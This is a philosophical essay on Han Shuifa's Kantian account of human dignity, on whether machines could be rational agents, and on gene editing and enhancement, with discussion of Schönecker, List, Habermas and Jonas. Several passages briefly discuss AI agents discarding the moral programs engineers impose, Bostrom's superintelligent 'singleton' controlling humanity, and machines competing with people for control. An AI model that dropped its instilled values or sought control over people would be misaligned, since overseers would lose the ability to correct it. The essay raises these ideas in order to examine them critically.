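# Han Shuifa on human dignity and intelligent machines

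## Han Shuifa and the ideas he takes from Kant

Han Shuifa (韩水法, born 1958) is a Chinese philosopher at Peking University who works mainly on political philosophy and Immanuel Kant. According to Peking University's *Section of Foreign Philosophy*, he received his doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 1988, holds a Changjiang distinguished professorship, teaches courses on the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the *Critique of Judgement* and Kant's practical philosophy, and published a book on Kant's doctrine of the thing in itself in 2006. In *Kant in China*, a short history he wrote for the Freunde Kants ("Friends of Kant") in 2021, he names himself as the first to retranslate the *Critique of Practical Reason* after China's reform and opening up. He sets out his views on artificial intelligence, gene technology and human standing in an article and a long interview. The article,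 *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence"), appeared in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China* in June 2019. In the interview, *The enduring legacy of Kant's philosophy*, Zovko (2025) asked him eleven questions for the September 2025 issue of the journal *Distinctio*.

Han assumes in both texts that his readers know Kant's philosophy. Most of what they need to know is in one short book, *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in which Kant looks for the supreme principle of morality.

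### Price and dignity

Kant holds that everything has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, something equivalent can replace it. A thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. (The blog post *Kant on Morality and Dignity* (2010) reproduces the lines in Mary Gregor's translation.) In a passage that McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant distinguishes two sorts of price. Whatever serves general human needs and inclinations has a market price, and whatever merely pleases a taste, without anyone needing it, has a fancy price. A sack of rice would be an example of the first and a pretty shell of the second, and another one, or some money, would make up for the loss of either. Dignity is an inner value, and according to Kant only morality and "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality" have it.

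Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status rather than a very large quantity of value. On his reading, having dignity means belonging to the group over which moral principles must hold universally. This makes a practical difference, because we then have to settle who has the status rather than how dignity compares with other values.

### A law for all rational beings

Kant begins from what he takes to be the common idea of duty. If "You ought not to lie" is a moral law, it must hold with absolute necessity. A rule based on facts about human psychology would lack that necessity, because it would hold only for creatures with that psychology. The obligation must therefore be grounded in reason alone, and Kant accepts that the prohibition on lying then applies to any other rational being as much as to humans.

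A being is rational in this sense if it can act according to its conception of a law. Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being has this capacity, which he calls a will (*Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, in an older English version). A falling stone conforms to gravity without having any idea of it, whereas someone who repays a debt because she thinks people ought to repay their debts is acting on a principle she grasps. In human beings, inclination often conflicts with reason, so the moral law takes the form of a command, an "ought". A perfectly good will, such as God's, would follow the same law without needing a command. Kant's theory therefore has room from the start for at least one non-human rational being, though one without needs or temptations.

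The commands come in two kinds. A hypothetical imperative applies to people only if they want something, so they can escape it by giving up the want. A categorical imperative applies whatever they want. Kant thinks there is only one categorical imperative, and its first formula requires each person to act only on a maxim (the principle behind an action) that she could at the same time will as a universal law.

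### Persons as ends in themselves

Han returns to the second formula. Kant reaches it by asking what could ground an unconditional command. He rules out the things people desire, because their worth depends on someone desiring them, and desires themselves, because he thinks a rational being would wish to be free of them altogether. If a categorical imperative exists, there must be something whose existence has absolute worth, an end in itself. Kant finds it in rational nature. He argues that each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end, and that every other rational being does the same on the same rational ground, so the principle holds for all of them. Beings without reason have only relative worth, as means, so he calls them things, while he calls rational beings persons.

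The argument depends mostly on the step from "I regard myself this way" to "every rational being is an end." Kant admits in a footnote that he only postulates this step here, and he promises the grounds for it in the book's last section.

The formula of humanity follows from this: treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". In an everyday version of Kant's own example, a man short of money asks a colleague for a loan and promises to repay it on Friday, knowing that he will not have the money by then. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, so his maxim fails the test of universal law. But the formula of humanity gets closer to what is wrong with it. The colleague cannot share the man's purpose because he has hidden it from her, and he is using her decision to lend as a means of getting money she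 never decided to give.

The word "merely" matters because, as Kerstein (2019) notes in *Treating persons as means*, it is often permissible to use other people, as students use their professors and diners use their waiters. On the Kantian view, it is wrong for a surgeon to take organs from an unwilling donor, even if doing so promotes the overall good. The line between permissible and wrongful use is less clear, and Kerstein reports that the conditions philosophers have proposed often clash with common understanding.

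Two further applications of the formula bear on Han's subject, the use of technology on people. The formula covers one's own person, so Kant denies that anyone may dispose of himself by maiming or killing himself. He leaves questions of detail, such as amputating a limb to save one's life, for a later work. He also says that leaving humanity undamaged is not enough. Human beings have predispositions to greater perfection, and a person who neglects his talents fails to further humanity as an end, though he does not destroy it.

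### Autonomy

Kant's answer to why anyone should obey this law is that a person is subject only to laws that her own will gives, and gives as laws for everyone. He calls this autonomy, from the Greek for "self" and "law". Earlier philosophers, he thinks, saw that duty binds people to laws, but then had to look for some interest that would attract or coerce them to comply. A command that works through an interest is conditional on that interest, so it isn't a moral command. He counts every principle other than autonomy as heteronomy, or law from elsewhere.

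Autonomy in this sense requires a law fit to hold for all rational beings, including whoever gives it, so it is very different from doing as one pleases. Kant imagines the result as a realm of ends, in which common laws unite rational beings who never treat one another merely as means. He concedes that this realm is only an ideal.

Han uses "autonomy" more loosely than Kant does. At the end of the 2019 article, he describes it as a standing and a power to make decisions when the future is undetermined, and he says there is no room for it where nothing needs deciding. Such decisions need not involve morality, so a being might have autonomy in Han's sense but not in Kant's. Han does not mention this difference. In another 2019 article, *自由的四个层面* ("Four Perspectives of Freedom"), he treats freedom as a capacity of consciousness, or reason, and accepts that nobody can yet explain why consciousness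 has it.

### Who can have dignity

"Humanity" in Kant's formula means rational nature, according to an editor's note in the English edition of Kant's *Groundwork*. The word causes a good deal of confusion because it sounds like the name of a species. The note draws on Kant's later division of human predispositions into animality, humanity and personality. Animality covers the instincts for survival, procreation and company. Humanity is the set of rational capacities for setting ends, finding means to them and combining those ends into a whole called happiness. Personality is the capacity to give oneself moral laws and to be accountable for following them. Humanity and personality are distinct because a being could conceivably set itself goals without being accountable to any moral law, and Kant ties dignity to the capacity for morality.

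Kant also ties dignity to having the capacity, not to behaving well. The man who makes the false promise acts badly but remains an end in himself. Han makes a similar point to Zovko when he says that every person innately has practical reason, though not everyone follows the moral law.

None of this mentions a body, a birth or a species, so Kant's theory does not exclude non-humans by definition. But it sets a demanding condition that is hard to check from outside. Kant warns that even when someone appears to act from duty alone, experience cannot rule out a hidden motive. In the passage where he sorts beings into persons and things, he discusses beings that owe their existence to nature and not to our will, and gives no separate rule for a rational being that people have made.

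### The four questions

Kant sums up philosophy in four questions: What can I know? What should I do? What may I hope? What is the human being? Han cites them from Kant's lectures on logic and regards them as still a valid outline for philosophy. In 2019 he also used them as a guide to what the many schools into which humanism has split have in common. He describes humanism as the current of thought in which human beings reflect on themselves, affirm themselves and find their direction.

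Han finds a concern with the new image of human existence that people themselves create, and with understanding how they create it. This concern presupposes some account of the human being's place and worth in the world. He then extends humanism well beyond its usual scope, arguing that all human activity, including production, science and technology, was humanist to begin with. He blames a narrower, literary humanism for the pessimism about science that spread in the twentieth century.

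Han has the most trouble with the fourth question. Philosophers have never agreed on what the human being is, and Han thinks that human beings have now started to change. He describes this as a change in the nature of the human being (人的性质), meaning people's biological and intellectual make-up. He avoids the usual Chinese word for human nature (人性) because it would suggest a change only in psychology, ideas and social character. Philosophers now have to explain what human beings are, what they will be after the change, and how the two are related.

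Han's emphasis here differs from that of the *Groundwork*. Kant insists that moral philosophy, when it gives laws to human beings, borrows nothing from knowledge about them. He can say who has dignity without a finished answer to the fourth question. It follows that a change in human biology would not affect the Kantian ground of dignity as long as the capacity for morality survived, though Han does not draw the conclusion in these terms.

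In 2025 Han returns to the questions. He tells Zovko that the first three come together in the fourth, and that "human" there means the general human being, which includes all persons rather than a particular group. He says this while defending Kant against the charge of racism, so the issue is whether Kant's theory applies to every member of the species. Kant's phrase "rational being" is broader and isn't limited to humans. Han also agrees with Zovko that the third question, which Kant scholars often connect with religion, should concern hopes for human life in this world, and he links it to the Confucian ideal of a Great Unity of human society.

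### Reason and prudential rationality

In the interview, Han also draws on Kant to distinguish reason (*Vernunft*) from prudential rationality (*Rationalität*). Reason is the capacity behind the Enlightenment motto *sapere aude*, dare to use your own reason, while prudential rationality deliberates and calculates the means to concrete ends. The distinction comes up after Zovko asks whether a global philosophy could unite Kant's questions. Han replies that rich and poor countries have conflicting interests, and that the right response is to keep the cosmopolitan ideal and look for workable steps towards it, such as finding a minimal shared interest, fitting pollution control to a country's economic development, and having wealthy countries set an example. He traces both the ideal and the search for workable steps to Kant's picture of human nature, which includes both capacities. The interview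 also translates *Rationalität* as "reasonableness", which is a little misleading because a reasonable person in ordinary English is a fair one, and Han is talking about calculation.

Kant makes a finer division in the *Groundwork* (*Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*), where he separates rules of skill, counsels of prudence and commands of morality. Rules of skill apply whatever the worth of the purpose. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal value in that each achieves its purpose. Prudence is skill in choosing the means to one's own happiness. Han's *Rationalität* covers both skill and prudence. His *Vernunft* is harder to place, because a motto about thinking for oneself is not yet a moral law. His earlier article *启蒙的第三要义* (2014) ("The Third Essential Meaning of Enlightenment") suggests how he connects the two. There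 he reads Kant's definition of enlightenment as a claim about autonomy. Its opposite is superstition, in which something outside the understanding governs the understanding. In the interview he says explicitly that practical reason legislates the moral law.

Han draws the distinction for human beings. A machine that found efficient means to whatever ends people gave it would show something like the second capacity, but on Kant's account that would not be enough for dignity. In 2019, Han takes a different approach to whether a machine could ever have the first capacity, asking whether a rational being has to be a living thing.

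## 2019: Could a machine be a rational being?

On 7 June 2019, Han gave a keynote lecture at an international Kant conference at his university. The programme lists it as "The Contemporary Theoretical Significance of Kant's Philosophy", and he told Zovko in 2025 that he had used it to discuss Kant and artificial intelligence. He thinks Kant's theoretical philosophy anticipates many of the basic problems people in the field now argue about. His article on humanism also came out in June 2019. In it, he sorts out which machines are candidates before he asks whether a machine could be a rational being.

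### Weak AI and the artificial agent

According to Han, people mostly agree about what "artificial" means in "artificial intelligence" but disagree about "intelligence". He quotes a textbook that defines AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better, and complains that this definition is merely descriptive. Engineers can work from it, but it doesn't specify what the machine would have if they succeeded.

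Han himself distinguishes weak AI from strong AI by who sets the goals. Weak AI pursues goals people choose, acts on their instructions and stops when they want it to. Strong AI learns, acts, sets goals and solves problems autonomously, and could do any intellectual work a human can. He loosely treats "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" as two names for strong AI, though a superintelligence would normally be far more capable than people. He calls a strong AI an artificial agent (人工自为者) and regards it as the counterpart of a human agent.

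Han translates "agent" as 自为者, roughly "one that acts of itself". Chinese writers often use 代理, which suggests someone who acts on another's behalf, but Han objects that the English word can also mean an individual, or something like one, that acts autonomously. He has a similar complaint about 通用人工智能, the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence". 通用 means "general-purpose", and to Han it sounds strongly passive. He replaces it with 一般, "general", because he takes this intelligence to be the equal of human intelligence and just as active. The new terms make his concept clearer, but they are not evidence that anyone could build such a machine.

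Han himself has a doubt about this. Human intelligence rests on life, and human agents metabolise, grow and reproduce. He asks whether an artificial agent would have to do the same. If it did not, he argues, it would be a material system whose conditions of existence people always supplied and controlled, so it could hardly be a real agent.

This treats supply and control as the same thing. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people for every breath and is still an agent. Han also says later in the article that artificial agents could not secure everything they need by themselves and would have to cooperate to be agents at all. So dependence on others cannot disqualify a machine. Control is a better reason to disqualify it, because a machine has rather fragile independence if its owner can switch it off whenever he dislikes its choices. But a prisoner is in a similar position, and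 on Kant's view he remains a rational being. Han's doubt is therefore a good reason to think that a machine in this position would have little practical independence, but a much weaker reason to deny that it could reason.

In 2019 Han reported a mainstream view that no artificial agent was in sight, because it was hard to see how an AI with its own purposes, emotion, association and imagination could arise. The systems then making progress were weak AI, which far outperformed people in particular domains. Yet he noticed that they had started to compose music, paint and write poems, and seemed to be developing more general abilities. Others took this as a sign that an artificial agent would certainly appear.

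### Four open questions

Han begins his questions about rational beings by remarking that Kant equates the human being with the rational being. This misreports Kant, or is at least too brief, because Kant treats humans as one kind of rational being, the kind with senses and desires. Kant also allows for holy wills, which have no inclinations to overcome. The Kant scholar Dieter Schönecker attributes holy wills to "God and other holy beings" in his chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection he edited with Hyeongjoo Kim.

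Han may only mean that Kant defines human beings by their reason. He needs this weaker reading anyway, because if "human" and "rational being" meant the same thing, a machine could be a rational being only by being human, and most of his questions would already be settled.

Han asks whether a rational being must be biological or could take some other physical form. Kant's theory doesn't require biology, as the example of God shows, but God is not something built, so the example helps little with computers. Han's discussion of AI elsewhere in the article is more relevant. He says AI mostly does not imitate the human mind, partly because scientists understand single neurons much better than they understand how neurons work together. Engineers had to find other ways to solve problems, and their success suggests to him that intellect can operate, and exist, in several different ways. This supports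 the possibility of other physical forms, at least for intellect (理智). Han does not argue that the same holds for reason (理性) in Kant's sense, though he moves between the two words.

Han asks whether an artificial agent must also have feeling and aesthetic sense, because human beings, as rational beings, share these along with intellect as part of their basic nature. That could mean that feeling is part of being rational, or only that it is part of being human. All human beings also have lungs, but that doesn't show that reasoning requires lungs. Han needs an argument that feeling is different, and doesn't give one here.

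If intellect is enough instead, humans would be one special type among several kinds of rational being. Han says this would show how far people still are from understanding themselves. He does not say that human dignity would suffer. On Kant's account it should not, since dignity is a status that one being can have without taking it from another.

The remaining possibility is that feeling is required and AI cannot attain it. Han asks whether feeling would then be a special human advantage over artificial general intelligence. "Advantage" is an odd word for this. If feeling is a condition of being an agent, a machine without it is not an agent at all, and there would be no general intelligence in Han's sense for humans to have an advantage over. The difference might also be temporary if machines lacked feeling only because engineers hadn't yet worked out how to produce it.

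Han leaves all of this open. He comes closer to a position in "Four Perspectives of Freedom", which appeared that September and ties freedom to consciousness. He names irreducibility, autonomous construction, free decision and imagination as the most fundamental characteristics of consciousness and its freedom. He also holds that scientific cognition and freedom are different sides of one activity, and that moral knowledge and knowledge of nature are both sides of freedom.

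If Han is right, a machine without consciousness would not be free, however well it pursued its goals, and it is doubtful that it would know anything in the full sense. Han does not apply the theory to machines. His definition of an artificial agent does not mention consciousness, and in the humanism article he writes only of what would follow "if" artificial agents were conscious. The two texts are therefore compatible with a machine that sets its own goals and counts as an agent but is not free. Such a machine would be difficult to identify if, as Han also believes, there is an unfathomable explanatory gap between the physical world and consciousness. Its builders might understand its design completely and still be unable to tell whether it was conscious.

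### Schönecker, Nan Xing and List

Schönecker gave a talk titled "Can Practical Reason be Artificial?" at the same Beijing conference, on the afternoon of Han's keynote. In his 2022 chapter, he answers no, based on what Kant says about feeling.

Schönecker grants that a computer might well apply Kant's test of universal law and conclude that the false promise is wrong, and that its behaviour would then accord with duty. But he argues that it could not act from duty, because beings with inclinations grasp the binding force of the moral "ought" through a feeling, which Kant calls respect. They use reason to work out what to do, and know through respect that they must do it. A being without feelings could therefore calculate the content of the law but never understand it as a command.

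Schönecker then has to show that computers have no feelings. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Feelings also have this experienced side, so a complete physical or functional description of a feeling leaves out what it is like to have it. He holds that there is nothing it is like to be a computer, so a computer cannot have feelings, including the feeling of respect that practical reason requires.

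Schönecker raises two problems for his own argument. The first is that holy beings have practical reason without needing a feeling of respect, so perhaps a computer that always followed moral rules would resemble them. He replies that holy beings have a will and computers do not, but admits it is hard to explain how a holy will acts for the sake of the law without any feeling. The second is that computers might come to have feelings. If minds evolved out of matter once, they could in principle develop out of a computer. Schönecker thinks this very unlikely, because even a single cell is extremely complex and a computer is primitive by comparison. In his view, a computer has no better claim to a mind than a sewing machine does.

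The second concession matters more. His chapter's title says that practical reason *cannot* be artificial, but this part of the argument supports only the claim that it probably isn't. He also has a stronger claim, that respect comes from a reason which is not a natural entity, so even a computer with feelings could not have it. But human beings are also made of matter, and if their brains do not prevent them from having such a reason, it isn't obvious why a machine's circuits would.

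The argument gives a reason, which Han left out, why practical reason requires feeling in any being with inclinations. It does not show that aesthetic sense is necessary. It also does not extend to theoretical thinking, since Schönecker is not convinced that thinking requires a self-conscious "I" and allows that computers may think in some sense without one.

Nan Xing, a colleague of Han's at Peking University, looks at relations between agents. In *人工智能体有自由意志吗* ("Do Artificial Agents Have Free Will?", 2021), he starts from the theory of reactive attitudes, such as the resentment people feel towards someone who wrongs them, and develops from it a concept of practical freedom with three conditions. Artificial agents can meet two of them, unpredictable behaviour and goals that may conflict, but have very serious difficulty meeting the third, a shared recognition of expectations and demands.

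If a colleague breaks a promise, for example, resenting her makes sense partly because she too accepts that people can demand that promises be kept. She can apologise, or argue that the demand was unfair. A scheduling program that drops an appointment can print an apology, but that hardly shows it accepts a demand from anyone. Nan's condition is easier to investigate than Schönecker's because it doesn't obviously require the machine to have a particular inner feeling. But it is harder for a machine to satisfy alone, because the recognition has to be mutual.

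Christian List requires much less in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), where he defines free will by three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent that acts on something like beliefs and goals, it must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. List would decide whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as such an agent.

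When a self-driving car stops at a junction, it may be more informative to say that the car represented a pedestrian ahead and had the goal of avoiding a collision than to list every operation in its processors. The representation caused the stop, in the sense List needs, if the car would have driven on without it and would still have stopped with it in similar circumstances. List doesn't think deterministic software undermines this account. Many microscopic states of the machine correspond to the same state at the level of beliefs and goals, so a description at that level can leave several actions open even when each microscopic state permits only one.

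The test excludes thermostats and simple chess computers because mechanical explanations of them work just as well. But List is prepared to ascribe free will to a system when it is too complex for non-intentional explanation to be practical, which seems to make its freedom depend partly on how good its investigators are. He can reply that explanatory success is evidence of a real capacity rather than what constitutes it, but then better explanations could overturn the evidence.

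List deposited the final version of his paper in August 2025. Other writers have applied his view or attacked it. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela studied two agents built on large language models and found that generative AI satisfies all three conditions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposite side, citing studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. These studies count somewhat against List, because he says he wants to capture the ordinary notion of choice and control that people use in everyday life and in court. They don't refute him, since people may be mistaken about robots.

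List's conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because he separates free will from consciousness and says that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. A system could pass his test without having anything Kant would call autonomy, and it could still be weak AI by Han's standard. List's example of a system that takes initiative is a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats nobody defined in advance. But people gave the drone its task, so it is weak AI by Han's definition.

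The AI systems of late 2026 are in much the same position as the drone. They work as agents, alone or in teams, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are far from the specialised AI that Han described in 2019, and they choose many of their own intermediate goals. But people still generally assign the overall task, supply the hardware and electricity, and decide when to stop, so most of these systems remain weak AI by Han's definition, however capable they are. They also cast doubt on his assumption that general intelligence and autonomy arrive together. List cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who regard today's leading language models as early examples of artificial general intelligence. If so, a machine can be general in Han's sense, or close to it, without being an artificial agent.

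### Living with other rational beings

If artificial agents do appear, Han expects them to change the human position directly. Humans, supposedly the only rational beings until then, would become one kind among several. He thinks discovering intelligent aliens would have the same effect or a greater one. He wants to keep the principle that reason is universal, but it would have to be compatible with more than one kind of intelligence.

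Autonomy would then have a double meaning. People already exercise it in relation to one another, and in future they would also have to face the autonomy of other possible rational beings. Han includes both standing (资格) and power (权力) in autonomy, but it is possible to have one without the other. An adult patient who refuses an operation has the standing to decide even if she is too weak to resist the surgeon. A burglar with a crowbar has the power to decide who enters a house but no standing to do so. An artificial agent might have a great deal of power, but Han does not settle the harder question of whether it would have standing. He says that human choices and decisions remain central to humanism, but does not explain what should happen when they conflict with a machine's.

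Kant's theory would provide part of an answer. If artificial agents were capable of morality, they would be ends in themselves, and they and human beings would be obliged to treat one another according to common laws. Han never draws this conclusion, and instead describes artificial agents as competing with human beings for control.

Han thinks intelligent agents that resembled humans would have to cooperate, because human knowledge comes from cooperation and human consciousness is a collective product. He also reports Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single superintelligence able to control humanity, and Yorick Wilks's complaint that this amounts to science fiction. Agents that cooperated would presumably form expectations of each other, which would go some way towards meeting Nan's missing condition. But they might recognise each other's demands and ignore those of people. Han admits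 that nobody can now work out how agents that did not resemble humans would behave.

For the same reason, he has little confidence in building human morality into machines. He argues that agents able to reproduce themselves must also be able to upgrade the programs people impose on them, and that nothing guarantees they would keep the moral ones. The first claim doesn't follow, since a machine could copy itself exactly without being able to redesign itself. Being able to discard a principle also wouldn't give a machine a reason to do so, and an agent that cared about honesty would have a reason to stay honest.

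Still, Han is right that the ability would remove the guarantee, and Kant's theory makes the difficulty clearer. A rule that governs a machine only because an engineer installed it is heteronomy, a law imposed from outside. A machine with autonomy in Kant's sense could delete the rule and still be bound by the moral law, because that law would come from its own reason. It might disobey the law, as people do. Han's definition of an artificial agent requires only that it set its own goals and puts no moral limit on them.

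## 2019: Human dignity as something that develops

The other half of Han's article on humanism is about people. He thinks gene editing, implants and brain-computer interfaces have begun to change human biology. He sees this as a continuation of human evolution that people should accept and, where they can, plan. Opponents often appeal to human dignity. Han regards dignity and rights as their most persuasive grounds, so he has to explain why these aren't enough to rule the changes out.

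The question was already practical when Han wrote. In November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to protect them against HIV. Dozono Toshihiko (2019), in *人間の尊厳・自律・生命* ("Human Dignity, Autonomy and Life"), recalls that critics mostly attacked the experiment as unsafe and unnecessary, since there are other ways to prevent infection. But Japan's main medical associations also said it disregarded human dignity.

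### Jonas, Habermas and the European Parliament

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas opposed every use of biotechnology on people beyond the prevention of hereditary disease. According to Han, Jonas thinks such interventions make humans the creators of other humans, a role no human may take. In this view, nature produced humans through evolution, and the products of human intellect fall outside nature. For Jonas, the issue is personal dignity and the ideal image of the human being, which in religious terms is the image of God.

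Han replies that genetic engineering only alters some features of a body that already exists, and that Jonas uncritically treats his own time's image of the human as fixed. The first point is true of the technology so far, which is all Han claims, but it won't support his case for long because he expects much deeper changes. His argument against the division between nature and intellect is stronger. People make their surroundings, which in turn affect them, so human products have long helped to shape human beings.

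The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, worries more about what one person does to another. He criticizes "liberal eugenics", which leaves parents free to choose their children's genes. Suppose parents edit an embryo to give their daughter a talent for mathematics, and she finds out at fifteen. If they had only sent her to extra lessons, she could dispute their reasons and later throw off their influence. She can't do this with the edit, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". She need not feel restricted if she welcomes the talent, but if she doesn't, she may feel that she shares the authorship of her life with the parents who chose her genes.

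Habermas also fears that the designed person could lose her standing as an equal, because she can never change places with her designer. Children, by contrast, normally outgrow their social dependence on their parents.

Habermas is not a genetic determinist, and in his view the daughter can still become a musician. The harm lies in how she understands herself, because he thinks people must see themselves as authoring their own lives to take responsibility for them. Han reports a cruder argument, in which other people have determined the child and her whole life therefore lacks autonomy.

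Han applies this argument to preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors test embryos in the laboratory and implant only those that pass. But the test does not change the genes of a child born after it. Habermas objects to the procedure mainly because it makes an embryo's existence conditional on its quality, and because nobody can presume the consent of an embryo that never becomes a person. He says he is unsure, though, whether parents who use it to prevent severe suffering are acting as a doctor would. Habermas accepts gene editing for clearly therapeutic purposes, because a doctor can then presume that the future patient would agree. Ren Xiangwei, in *哈贝马斯对基因技术医疗应用的伦理思考及其启示* ("Habermas' Ethical Reflection on the Medical Application of Gene Technology and Its Enlightenment"), draws two principles from this, recovery and possible consent.

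The third opponent is the European Parliament, whose *Resolution on Cloning* (1997) condemned human cloning for any purpose, including fertility treatment and tissue transplantation. The Parliament passed it on 12 March 1997, less than three weeks after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep from an adult cell. The Parliament said that cloning violates fundamental rights, offends human dignity, requires experiments on humans, and breaches equality by permitting "a eugenic and racist selection of the human race". Han mentions only the objections about dignity and rights, and quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called the resolution a hasty reaction. The British government told its parliament in 2000 that such resolutions "have no legal status", according to Hansard (2000).

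The European Parliament also asserted that each individual has a right to "his or her own genetic identity". This claim comes closest to what Han dislikes, which is tying human standing to a particular biology. Identical twins share a genome, and nobody thinks they have less dignity for it. The Parliament could answer that nobody chose the twins' genes for them, but that answer relies on Habermas's point about design rather than on the uniqueness of the genome.

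### Dignity as an achievement

Han replies briefly that philosophers of Habermas's school have a rigid understanding of dignity because they treat present society as permanent. In his view, human dignity is the result of continuing evolution and progress. Tying it to people as they are today therefore lowers them, because it leaves out their ability to develop.

It is unclear what has evolved. Han may mean that people have come to recognise dignity more widely. On this reading, a slave in ancient Rome had the same dignity as his owner, but people took many centuries to recognise it. Kant could agree, but we can't determine whether to edit embryos from the history of how people came to recognise dignity.

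Or Han may mean that dignity itself has grown along with human abilities. This would support his conclusion better, since further improvement might then bring further dignity. But it would also be a dangerous belief, because a woman with an expensive brain implant could then have more dignity than her neighbour, and someone with a severe intellectual disability could have less than either. Han never says this, and his concern for equality suggests he wouldn't accept it.

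The charge of rigidity fits Jonas better than Habermas, who gives his own history of how dignity developed. Habermas writes that dignity went with rank in earlier societies, so a king's differed from a workman's, and that people later came to attach it to the person as such. He denies that it is a natural property "like intelligence or blue eyes" and thinks it has meaning only between people who respect one another as equals. He doesn't ascribe human dignity in this strict sense to embryos. Habermas can therefore accept that dignity is an achievement, and he fears that people will lose a part of that achievement, the equality between generations.

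Han could have given the simpler Kantian reply that dignity survives any genetic change that leaves the capacity for morality intact. But Kant's formula of humanity would still apply to how people make the change. Parents who edited an embryo purely to have a violinist to show off would be using their child merely as a means, even if she turned out healthy and talented.

There seems to be no published reply to Han's article, though other Chinese philosophers have written on the same dispute. In *人类增强伦理中的伦理自然主义批判* ("A Critique of Ethical Naturalism in the Ethics of Human Enhancement"), Ji Haiqing (2020) takes a view of Habermas close to Han's. Ji considers Habermas's criticism of enhancement outdated and too dependent on intuitions that go beyond experience. Ji concludes that it cannot justify laws to control enhancement, and prefers to scrutinize the technology empirically. That seems fair,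 since Habermas predicts how children will feel about an edit and concedes that people might get used to it and say "so what?"

### The early humans who refused to cook

Han's main argument against stopping at present human nature is a thought experiment. He imagines that the earliest modern humans had shared today's worries. Some would have opposed cooked food because it would give people bigger brains and longer lives, and a few exceptionally clever people would then increase inequality. They would have opposed houses because people who moved into them would lose their culture. They would have opposed clothing because it seemed to deny the human body and unfairly let its wearers survive in cold places where others could not.

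If these objectors had won, the civilisation in which people now discuss such questions would not exist. Han argues that anyone proud of that civilisation thereby approves of the early humans who went beyond their existing abilities. He thinks the early humans most likely never considered the matter and that, if so, people today should be glad they didn't.

Just before this story, Han says that the earliest modern humans were anatomically no different from people today, and he describes their biology as unchanged until now. This doesn't quite fit the story, in which the objectors are right to fear cooking only if it would have changed their bodies. Han supports his view with a long record of cultural change and a guess about biology. He admits that the biological changes now in prospect are far greater than any since those first humans.

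Still, the story counts against a blanket rule that exceeding present human abilities is wrong merely because they are the present ones. Such a rule would also have made it wrong to start wearing coats. But Jonas and Habermas don't hold quite this rule, since both leave room for preventing disease.

It does much less to justify planned change. Being glad of a result doesn't require approving of how it came about. A man whose parents met as refugees may be glad to exist without approving of the war that displaced them. People today are also judging the changes that led to them, so their judgment leaves out the groups that died out from some bad innovation.

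Planning could make change safer, because people can test an intervention and stop if it goes badly, which nobody could do with unplanned evolution. It also makes someone answerable, and Habermas points out that once parents can choose genes, a child can blame them for what they left out as well as for what they put in. An inherited edit is much harder to give up than a disappointing new food, and Han himself notes that this is why the debate concentrates on reproductive cells.

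The thought experiment doesn't answer Habermas because it has no designer: nobody in Han's cave cooks meat to produce a particular child with a particular career. To test Habermas's view, the story would need a chief who decided before each birth whether the child would be a hunter or a singer, and fixed the child's body accordingly. Many people who are happy about cooking would object to a chief doing this.

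Habermas himself reports a better objection, from the American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy. They asked why it should matter to someone whether her genes came from chance or from another person's decision. She can neglect a designed talent as easily as an inherited one. Han's loose idea of autonomy would support them, because a girl with edited genes can still decide nearly everything for herself. Habermas answers that editing harms her sense of herself, not her options. But he also imagines parents who drill a small child into a tennis champion before she can accept or refuse, and he concedes that his argument loses much of its force if natural and social fate are hard to tell apart.

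Wang Lingzhi (2026), in *"人性"能否作为支持或反对人类增强的理由* ("Can 'Human Nature' Be Used as a Reason to Support or Oppose Human Enhancement"), doubts that arguments from human nature can settle anything. Wang describes a "gratitude" argument for forbidding enhancement, based on the idea that unaltered genes are the root of being human, and a "creative" argument for supporting it, based on the idea that human nature demands self-improvement. Wang finds both defective. Han's view is close to the creative argument, and one weakness is that even if people have always changed themselves, it doesn't follow which change they should make next.

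### Exchangeable memories

Han also considers brain–computer interfaces, and what would happen if a chip could supply memories to the brain. People could learn far faster, and manufacturers could produce and upgrade some mental abilities to order. But he thinks a person can identify herself from the inside as the same person only through memory. If people could store and exchange whole sets of memories, one body could have several identities in turn, and several bodies could share a single identity.

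Suppose a woman signs a loan agreement and then swaps her memories for another set. When the bank calls, she sincerely denies having borrowed anything. Meanwhile, three other people have loaded a copy of her old memories, and each of them remembers signing. If memory decides who someone is, she is no longer the borrower, and each of those three people is.

The three cannot all be the woman, because they are not one another. One might repay the bank while another refuses. So memory can settle only who a person takes herself to be, not who she is. Han partly allows for this by separating subjective identification (认同) from the identity (同一性) that others can check. He says DNA tests made the second kind reliable, but gene technology and implants now put it in doubt again. This seems exaggerated for the devices people have now, since nobody doubts that a patient with a new hip is the same person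 as before the operation.

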